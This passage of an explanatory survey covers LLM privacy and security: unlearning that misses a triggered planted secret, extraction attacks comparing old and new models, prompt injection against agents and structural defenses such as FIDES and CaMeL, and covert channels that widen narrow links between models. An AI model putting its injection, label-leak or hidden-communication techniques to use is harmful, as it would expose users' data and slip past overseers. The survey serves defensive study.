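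One method, gradient difference, makes the model worse at predicting the document while preserving its performance on other text. The other, NPO, is a gentler version of it. The table shows how often the model revealed the secrets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the text it was meant to retain, so lower is better.

| Model and method | Ordinary secret, before → after | Triggered secret, after | Perplexity, before → after |
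|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, NPO | 0.92 → 0.02 | 0.81 | 22.5 → 28.4 |
| Pythia, gradient difference | 0.92 → 0.04 | 1.00 | 22.5 → 42.8 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.83 → 0.12 | 1.00 | 21.3 → 21.8 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 0.83 → 0.08 | 1.00 | 21.3 → 60.2 |

Unlearning removed most of the ordinary secret in every case. But the check never used the trigger phrase, so it couldn't detect the other secret. The data used to preserve the model's performance also still included the documents containing the trigger, so the training reinforced that secret.

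This setup is artificial, since someone had to plant the trigger. A developer who searched the training data for the secret's exact text would have found the extra documents. But that search would miss a secret written in another form, and testing a limited number of prompts can't rule out that an untested one would reveal the secret. For a differentially private model, the limit on extraction depends on how many records contain the secret, and it holds for every prompt.

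Ha and colleagues' own method, Whiteout, overwrites a fact instead of suppressing it. It fine-tunes the model on about ten examples that give a person a false birthday, email address or home address, so that the model gives the false answer. In tests on seven models, the protection held up against jailbreaks, retraining and lower-precision weights. Whiteout is still a training-based mitigation, with no proof that the true answer is gone. It also makes the model say false things about people, and Ha and colleagues warn that others could use the technique to plant misinformation.

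### When exact deletion leaks

The strictest form of unlearning, called exact unlearning, is to discard the model and train a new one without the record. Its guarantee is stronger than differential privacy's because the record has no influence at all on the new model.

But the guarantee covers only the new model, and someone may have kept the old one. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that an attacker with both can extract more than from the old model alone. The attack looks for words that became less likely after the deletion. It scores each possible next word by

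log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give the word, and w sets how much weight the difference gets.

Suppose a deleted medical record says that a patient has diabetes. The old model gives "asthma" a 40% chance and "diabetes" 30%, so its best guess is wrong. The new model gives "asthma" 40% and "diabetes" 10%. With w = 2, a word's score corresponds to p_old² / p_new, which is 0.4 for "asthma" and 0.9 for "diabetes". "Diabetes" now scores higher because its probability fell from 30% to 10%, and that drop reveals what the record contained.

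Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the data removed. An attacker who knew the first half of each deleted passage tried to recover the second half. On MUSE, a standard test of unlearning, the attacker recovered 10.1% of the passages from the small model Phi-1.5 before deletion and 0.4% after. With access to both versions, the attacker recovered 22.4%. For the larger Llama 2 7B, the gain from using both was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%.

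As in the earlier example with the secret bit and the key, the attacker has a second path to the record, here the old model. A developer who has released a model's weights can't take them back. If the model is available only over the internet, the attacker must have saved its probabilities before the deletion.

Differential privacy would limit this attack too. If the developer had trained the old model with ε at 2, the limit of 2 would still apply to an attacker with both models, because the new model was trained without the record and adds no information about it. If both models had been trained on the record, each with ε at 2, the privacy losses would add up to a combined ε of at most 4.

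### Keeping the data out

A model can't memorize a phone number that never appears in its training data in any form. Filtering the data before training therefore gives an exact guarantee for whatever the filter removes, without adding noise or reducing accuracy on other facts. As with the résumé parser, it is hard to make sure the filter catches everything.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that finds and masks personal information in text. Any such filter will miss some cases, and one that caught 99% of a million phone numbers would leave 10,000 in the data. Ha and colleagues found birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a widely used web dataset that had already been filtered. Masking a name may not hide it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites research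 in which attackers worked out masked details from the surrounding text.

Filtering and differential privacy can offset each other's weaknesses. Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model card states that the company filtered out some personal information before training. A filter that removes most copies of a secret may leave few enough for the privacy guarantee to be meaningful. The guarantee then limits what the model can reveal about the copies the filter missed.

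Developers can also filter whole subjects out of training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. It is unclear how far this approach can go. Thinking Machines Lab says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it is researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence.

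A developer who wants to use sensitive data for only some purposes can train a separate module on it. FlexOlmo, a design that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, lets each data owner train a module of a larger model without sharing the data. Anyone running the model can leave that module out, which removes the data's influence without retraining, because the rest of the model never trained on it. While the module is in use, it can still leak what it has memorized.

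Segal and colleagues limit leakage during use by combining models trained on different data. If only one model was trained on a secret, the other can make it less likely to appear in the output. A simple version takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each word, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In their example, the first model has memorized one of ten possible next words and gives it a 91% chance, with 1% for each of the others. The second model gives every word 10%. The lower values are 10% for the memorized word and 1% for each of the other nine, which add up to 19%. After rescaling, the memorized word has a 53% chance, down from 91% in the first model.

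The simple version guarantees that no word becomes more than 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times as likely as under either model. But here that still allows the memorized word to come out more than half the time. Dividing each model's probabilities by their geometric mean before taking the lower values reduces the chance to 15%. Segal and colleagues' full method also resets most words to the original model's relative probabilities, keeping only the few fine-tuning changes that matter most. In their tests, it gave the strongest protection of the methods compared, with no measurable loss of quality. The guarantee assumes that at least one model is safe, so it doesn't help if both have memorized the same secret.

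## Can a design stop untrusted text from steering an AI agent?

Private training protects the records a model learned from, but an AI agent also handles private information while it works. Agents read text written by strangers, and they act by calling tools, which are programs that send email, search the web or move money. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email, from an attacker, contains an instruction to forward a confidential message to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attacker has carried out a *prompt injection*.

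Prompt injection is a failure of invariance. Let x be everything the agent reads, let g add an instruction to the part that outsiders wrote, and let f give the agent's tool calls. A secure agent would satisfy f(g·x) = f(x), meaning that the added instruction would not change its tool calls. Deleting the outsiders' text would achieve this, much as the résumé parser deletes names, but then the agent could not summarize that text.

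Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. A website might build a command by pasting a visitor's name between quotation marks. A visitor who typed a quotation mark could end the name early, and the database would read the rest of the entry as part of the command. Parameterized queries solved this problem, while better detection of malicious entries did not. With these queries, the database fixes the structure of the command before it receives the name, so it can treat whatever the visitor types only as a name.

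*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fix doesn't carry over directly. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, as SQL does. A language model receives both as one stream of tokens, and its training teaches it to follow instructions wherever they appear.

### The inseparability theorem

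In June 2026, Pant and colleagues published a theorem about an agent's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. It states that no mechanism inside this shared stream can guarantee that these decisions are unaffected by how untrusted text is encoded. Under such a guarantee, the text's meaning could still affect the decisions, but a request in plain English and the same request in a computer encoding would have to lead to the same decision.

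The property isn't quite the same as resisting prompt injection. An agent that obeyed every injected instruction, however encoded, would have it.

The theorem applies to a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together, has no tamper-proof way to keep them apart, and bases its control decisions on the result. It does not cover designs that encode the two separately, designs whose attention masks keep untrusted tokens from affecting control decisions, or systems in which an outside program decides which tool calls to allow.

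The proof starts with the problem of telling where a piece of text came from by looking at the model's internal vectors. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible detector has an error rate of

½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At TV = 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. Next, Pant and colleagues show that attention carries untrusted content into the computation of control decisions. The last ingredient is their finite-coverage lemma, which rules out a guarantee based only on training examples.

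The first step requires the two distributions to overlap. They clearly do at the input, where a word like "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume the distributions also overlap in the later layers, where the model makes its decisions. They argue that complete separation would leave the model unable to process user input in the same space as instructions.

But a network could reserve one number in each vector for the source, +1 for trusted and −1 for untrusted, and use the rest to process the content. The vectors for trusted and untrusted text would then never overlap. The network would need a reliable cue to set that number, such as a marker token that the surrounding software never allows in untrusted text.

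Their measurements don't settle the matter either. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the vectors of 300 system prompts with those of 300 user messages and found a distance of 0.61 at the first layer, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last. This is a distance between distributions, and it can be near zero even when the two sets of vectors don't overlap, if the gap between them is tiny. The two sets of texts also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't show how the model represents the same sentence as a system prompt and as a user message.

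Dropping the overlap assumption doesn't make agents safe, though, because a model might identify the source of every token and still follow instructions in untrusted text. The theorem doesn't apply to ASIDE, a design that gives instructions and data different vectors from the first layer. But ASIDE's attention layers can still carry data into a decision, so its resistance to being steered by that data depends on training. Without the overlap assumption, the theorem's conclusion depends on the finite-coverage lemma.

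### One model plans and another reads

A structural defense works even if the models are easy to fool. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic version, the *dual LLM* pattern, in 2023. It uses a planner, which can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software passes values between them. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague, the system works as follows:

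1. The planner reads the user's request and calls the tool that fetches the emails.
2. The software stores the emails in memory and shows the planner only a name for them, such as EMAILS.
3. The planner asks for a summary of EMAILS. The quarantined model writes one, and the software stores it as SUMMARY.
4. The planner orders the email tool to send SUMMARY to the colleague, and the software fills in the text.

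The planner (h in the earlier notation) receives the same input, T(x), whatever the emails contain. The choice of tools and the recipient are therefore invariant to the emails by construction, but the emails can still change the text of the summary.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper supports the designs with informal arguments and case studies.

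| Pattern | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Data can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
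| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | The quarantined model can return false content |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, which then runs on the data | Data can still change the content of a message |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The prompt still determines the first action |

In one example of map-reduce, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A malicious file can make the model that reads it misclassify it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same thing by submitting a fake invoice.

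### Labels on every value

Separating the models controls which tools the agent calls. To control which values go into those calls, a system can label every piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that combines labels with the dual-model design.

A FIDES label records whether a value is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value is, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

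Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy. For example, it might allow an email only if the decision to send it came from trusted data and every recipient may read the contents. If the planner reads an untrusted value directly, its later decisions become untrusted too, and the program blocks any consequential call. FIDES therefore hides a value from the planner only when reading it would have this effect.

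Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to check for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one, the planner can't know in advance whether to create the event. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer. An attacker can then influence that one decision but can't pass the planner new instructions.

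Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce *explicit secrecy*, meaning that secret data can't flow directly into public outputs. The theorem doesn't cover what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent books a taxi when a confidential calendar shows a meeting and does nothing otherwise, the taxi company can infer the meeting from the booking. Full noninterference would prevent this kind of leak, but they considered it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent to write anything public after using a tool that may read secrets. The proof also assumes that the language model is deterministic.

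Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Against an ordinary agent without checks, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES with policy checks on, none did, after the researchers set aside three cases that the benchmark counted as successful attacks but that broke none of their policies. They labeled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. In a real deployment, someone would have to label the data without knowing where attacks would come from.

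The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, but on average it completes about 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Part of the gap comes from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling named values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other tasks fail because they require what the policy is designed to prevent. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

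### How labels can leak

A system that tracks labels can miss a flow. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL, a leading dual-model system whose planner writes a program for each task. One involves a branch of the program that doesn't run. Suppose a program starts with two public variables, a and b, both set to yes. It then takes two steps:

- If the secret is yes, set a to no.
- If a is yes, set b to no.

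A simple tracker adds a "secret" label to a variable only when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret.

| | Secret is yes | Secret is no |
|---|---|---|
| After the first step | a is no, labeled secret | a is yes, labeled public |
| After the second step | b is yes, labeled public | b is no, labeled public |

In both cases, b ends up equal to the secret but labeled public. When the secret is yes, the second branch doesn't run, so the tracker never updates b's label.

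The other leak comes from retries. Whether the tracker blocks a program can depend on a secret, so a single run can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. CaMeL's tracker ran inside an ordinary loop that retried after each failure without carrying over the labels. If each attempt can reveal a different yes-or-no answer, 14 attempts are enough to work out a four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ is more than the 10,000 possible PINs.

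LLMbda, a programming language built by Garby and colleagues, prevents the first leak by stopping any program that would change public state inside a branch chosen by a secret. Stopping can itself reveal something about the secret, so their noninterference theorem doesn't cover whether a program finishes. If a program always finishes, secret or untrusted inputs can't change the probability of any result outside their own class.

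Retries also have to happen inside the language, where the labels persist. An error message based on untrusted data would therefore make every later attempt untrusted. To avoid this, Randori, the agent Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, debugs its plan in a simulated environment with trusted data before running it on the real data.

The proof checker Lean verified the theorems, which apply to the same interpreter that calls the language model. The theorems assume that the program contains all its tools and data sources, and the benchmark met this condition by simulating a bank. A policy works only if developers also label the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

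### The two attacks that succeeded

Garby and colleagues ran Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks, combining 16 user tasks with nine attacks, three language models and three repetitions. Two of the 1,296 attacked runs failed, both with GPT-5.2 on the same task and under the same attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

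The label check allowed the payment because Randori can *endorse* untrusted data, which means relabeling it as trusted. With endorsement turned off, the system blocked the attack but also couldn't pay a genuine bill from a file. The labels don't distinguish a real bill from a forged one, since both come from the same untrusted file. CaMeL's developers had found the same kind of attack in their own evaluation and excluded it from the threats their system was meant to stop.

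Endorsing a value removes the guarantee that untrusted data can't influence the actions that use it. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement still can't cause secret data to reach a public output. Randori also writes its endorsements into the plan before it reads any untrusted data, so an attacker can't add new ones. But the language doesn't prevent the planner from endorsing more than the task needs.

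A narrower endorsement gives up less protection. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, the system can endorse just the category, and the attacker can only choose among those categories.

The near-perfect score is partly due to the benchmark. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so separating the planner from the data is enough to stop it. Both failures occurred in the 423 runs of the other 47 combinations. Even a perfect score on those 47 would show only, with 95% confidence, that the system resists at least 92.4% of such attacks.

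With no attack, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the runs. CaMeL completed 66.7% without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points or more. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its advantage over CaMeL with checks doesn't come from the language alone. Turning off endorsement lowered Randori's completed runs from 36 to 30 of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

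The dual-model design can also protect teams of agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes an extension of CaMeL that stopped every attack in one benchmark. In another benchmark, its average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own safeguards.

### How trained defenses compare

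Developers can also train a model to ignore injected instructions, warn it in the prompt, or filter what it reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had used fixed or weak attacks, so their results were a poor guide to how well a defense works against someone who has studied it.

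Training agents on more injection attacks doesn't necessarily protect them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that such training left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may just contain the same one many times.

The newest commercial models do much better than those 12 defenses did. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside content, which is about one failure in 35 for hidden instructions.

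A run of 129 trials without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, by a rule of thumb for such runs, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks. The setting and the number of attempts also matter. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

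Structural defenses haven't faced the same scrutiny. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested them on fixed sets of attacks, the method that made the earlier defenses look strong. Many of these systems have no proof of security. Others have proofs that cover every attack within their assumptions, but attackers can look for ways around those assumptions.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of one such system, Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of rules. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works. The researchers wrote injections meant to get that model to allow a malicious call. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and they repeated the study three times.

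| Attack success rate | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did worse on average than the standard one, perhaps because making the injection look harmless to the model writing the rules also made the agent less likely to follow it. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with fixed checks being harder to defeat than trained ones, but doesn't prove it. They tested one defense against one type of handwritten attack, using a weak agent, and didn't try automated attacks or attacks that use only permitted actions. The office tasks provided no evidence about Progent because no attack succeeded there even without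 it.

Under the standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

### Harms that remain

Most of these designs protect actions, but an attacker can do damage with text alone. In the dual-model example, a malicious email can make the quarantined model leave out a deadline, invent a decision or return an empty summary. The planner then uses the right tool to send that summary to the right colleague, and every label is correct. A stricter policy could require the text of a message to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of untrusted emails.

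The labels can also be wrong from the start. Most systems trust whatever the user enters, so text the user pastes from a malicious website gets the same authority as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so if a developer forgets to label untrusted data, the system will trust it.

Some systems ask the user to approve an action that the labels would otherwise block. The user can then judge whether a bill is genuine, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without looking closely. An attacker can also write the bill to deceive the user instead of the model.

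## Can a narrow channel prevent hidden communication?

The agent system FIDES can limit the model that reads untrusted text to a yes-or-no answer. Designers can similarly narrow the connection between any two parts of a system, so that little information can pass, when one part holds information that the other shouldn't get.

The size of the limit comes from counting messages. If a channel can deliver any one of N messages, each use carries at most log₂ N bits. A choice among four labels therefore carries at most 2 bits. A reply of 500 tokens, freely chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, has a ceiling of

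500 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 8,300 bits,

or about a kilobyte. Ordinary prose carries much less, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense, but a guarantee has to allow for a sender that doesn't write ordinary prose. Both ceilings hold by construction.

Limiting how much information each use can carry doesn't limit the total. A sender that knows a 128-bit encryption key can pass it through the four-label channel in 64 uses. If the channel is used to sort 1,000 customer messages a day, sending the key takes less than two hours.

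The limit also doesn't control which bits pass. A narrow channel protects well against harms that take many bits, such as copying out a document, but poorly against harms that take only one. A lender's yes-or-no decision is one bit, which is just enough to approve everyone in one of two equally large groups and nobody in the other. One bit can also reveal whether a patient has HIV.

### The confinement problem

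Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants the results, but doesn't want the program to send the data to the program's owner.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file the owner can read. Others use things that weren't meant for communication. For example, the program can hide information in the amount of the bill the owner receives. A program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, while a second program measures the changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind a *covert channel*. It is noisy, but as long as the effect on the machine isn't zero, the sender can get information through reliably, if slowly, by repeating it. The free disk space in the earlier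 example of Alice and Bob leaks information in a similar way.

Lampson's remedy for bills and covert channels is *masking*, in which the customer, not the program, determines what goes into them. The customer can work out the bill in advance from published prices. The operating system can make the program's disk use follow a fixed pattern by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. This can take a lot of computing resources, so Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead for customers willing to accept some leakage.

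Steven Lipner took up the problem in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that engineers could close the file and billing channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". One idea was to give each user a virtual clock that depends only on that user's own activity, but users can still measure real time by looking at a clock on the wall.

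Engineers mostly settled for slowing covert channels instead of eliminating them. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers accepted covert channels slower than one bit per second in most settings. At one bit per second, a 128-bit key leaks in about two minutes.

The same leaks can widen a narrow channel between AI models. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* describes timing channels as transmitting information by when something happens rather than what happens. If the receiver of a four-label answer can also tell a quick answer from a slow one, there are eight possible messages, and each answer can carry up to 3 bits instead of 2. Retries and error messages add more capacity, as they did in the flow-tracking systems. To calculate the channel's limit, the designer has to count everything the receiver can observe.

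### Predicting through named concepts

In a *concept bottleneck model*, each value in the narrow channel is a score for a concept that people understand. One network takes an image and scores the concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings. A second network receives only the scores and predicts the species. People can check which concepts led to a prediction and correct any wrong scores. For instance, if an X-ray shows bone spurs that the model missed, a radiologist could correct that score, and the diagnosis would change accordingly.

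This works as claimed only if the score for "black wings" carries no information except whether the wings are black. In most of these models the scores are *soft*, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.91 and 0.94 both mean "probably black", but the second network can respond to the difference, and joint training can give that difference a meaning. With 22 concepts, yes-or-no answers carry at most 22 bits, while 22 32-bit numbers can carry up to 704.

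*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) used the task of telling odd digits from even ones, with only the concepts "4" and "5" and a dataset that contained neither digit. The concepts were useless because the right score for both was always no, yet soft scores still helped to predict the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeated the test on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the labels. Soft scores gave high accuracy, and rounding them to yes or no (*hard* concepts) reduced it to about 50%, which is chance.

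Good accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model is using its concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that even random, meaningless concepts usually preserve the information needed to tell classes apart, once the number of concepts is proportional to how many numbers describe the image. If an image is described by two numbers, a and b, and the "concepts" are a + b and a − b, the second network can recover both numbers exactly.

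### What rounding costs

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several designs on tasks where the concepts left out useful information. In one task, the models had to name an object's shape in images from Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn rooms. The concepts covered the object's color and size, which are weak clues to its shape. The researchers selected the images so that color and size determined the shape only when combined with the floor and wall colors, which were not among the concepts.

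| Accuracy | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 (photos) | CUB (birds) | AwA2 (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
| Soft concepts | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Hard concepts, autoregressive | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Hard concepts, stochastic | 29.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| Penalty on extra information, weak | 100.0% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
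| Penalty on extra information, strong | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

The model with soft concepts named every shape correctly, which it could not have done from color and size alone. With hard concepts, accuracy fell to about 30%. Accuracy fell much less on photos, birds and animals, where the concepts describe more of what the task requires.

Rounding alone doesn't ensure that the concepts match their labels. The bird dataset has 200 species, so naming one takes only log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If the two networks train together to predict species, the first can use its 22 yes-or-no answers as a code for the species, regardless of their labels. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) therefore attributes the absence of leakage in hard models both to the concepts being yes-or-no values and to the first network learning them separately, with no reward for getting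 the final task right.

Even then, the first network may use the wrong evidence to recognize a concept. If it learns to detect webbed feet partly from water in the background, its mistakes will depend on the background, and the second network can detect that pattern.

### A penalty on extra information

The last two rows of the table come from Almudévar and colleagues' own method, which keeps soft scores but discourages them from carrying anything extra. Let X be the image, C_j the true value of concept j, and Z_j the score for it. Ideally,

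I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0,

which means that anyone who already knows whether the wings are black learns nothing more about the image from the score.

Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for a real network, so the method penalizes an upper bound on it. It assigns each concept a target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. For each concept, the bound is the average over all images of

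½(f_j(x) − target)²,

where f_j(x) is the score before the noise. Suppose the network gives 3.5 to half the images with black wings and 2.5 to the other half. The penalty is 0.125 in natural units, or 0.18 bits. That sounds negligible, but if all 22 concepts behave this way, the bound on the total is about 4 bits, twice what it takes to pass a choice among four labels.

This is an *information-bottleneck penalty*, a training objective that penalizes the network for passing information. The hard limit of 22 bits holds for any weights, but under the penalty a network will still leak information if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. The penalty is also averaged over the training images, so it doesn't limit how much information passes on unusual ones.

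On Shapes3D, Almudévar and colleagues trained new classifiers to estimate how much the scores revealed about the floor and walls beyond what the concepts explained. Soft scores removed 18.1% of the uncertainty, and the weak penalty reduced this to 2.5%. The model with the weak penalty still named every shape correctly despite so little measured leakage, possibly because the first network worked out the shape and passed that on, which a test for floor and wall colors could largely miss. Only stronger penalties brought accuracy down to about 30%. On photos, the strong penalty barely reduced the measured leakage, from 18.5% to 17.6%.

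*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) favors a similar penalty as a compromise, because rounding prevents leakage but can discard details the task needs. That is reasonable for a developer who wants less leakage, but not for one who needs a limit on it.

Measurements of leakage can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as the information their concept scores gave about the answer beyond what the true concepts gave. ECBM scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. But ECBM predicts the answer directly from the image, so the extra information doesn't have to pass through its concept scores.

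### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete and a model that can use only the listed concepts will be inaccurate.

To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga gave a bird classifier only 22 concepts, along with 500 extra numbers whose use was unrestricted. During training, the model also had to predict the species with the true concepts filled in, which encouraged it to keep using them. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to leak very little, and recognized the concepts about equally well. Its predictions improved when someone corrected its concepts. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two low-leakage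 models trained from different random starting points.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and correctable. But it doesn't help a designer who wants to rule out an influence, since 500 unrestricted numbers could easily encode a person's race. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage raises legitimate concerns about fairness and privacy but regards them as problems of neural networks in general.

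Guide Labs, a startup, has built a concept bottleneck into a language model. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that forces every prediction through concepts people can interpret. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data, and that users can suppress a concept without retraining. The image experiments suggest also checking whether such a model's remaining concepts still carry information about a suppressed one.

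### Answering from written reasoning alone

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the question is still in their input when they answer, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the reasoning. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the model reads the question and writes up to a fixed number of tokens of reasoning. The software then deletes the question, and the model has to answer from the reasoning alone. This creates a chain, question → reasoning → answer, so by the data-processing inequality the answer can't contain more information about the question than the reasoning does.

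Training rewards reasoning that makes the right answer more likely. The reward is

ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′),

where π is the probability the model in training gives the correct answer, and the terms with a prime come from the untrained model and its own reasoning. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original way of writing. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

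| Accuracy | Before training | Answers from reasoning alone | Can also see the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The restriction lowers scores by 3.6 points on average, with most of the loss on MMLU. It also makes the answers depend more on the written reasoning. When Viteri and colleagues deleted or scrambled parts of the reasoning on ARC-Challenge, the restricted model's accuracy fell 25 points more than the unrestricted model's. On addition, both models were about equally sensitive to these changes.

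None of this shows that the text means what it appears to mean. On ARC-Challenge, the model could write 50 tokens, which can carry more than 800 bits, while an answer to a four-option question needs only 2 bits. The model could settle on an answer while reading the question and then write a plausible argument for it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

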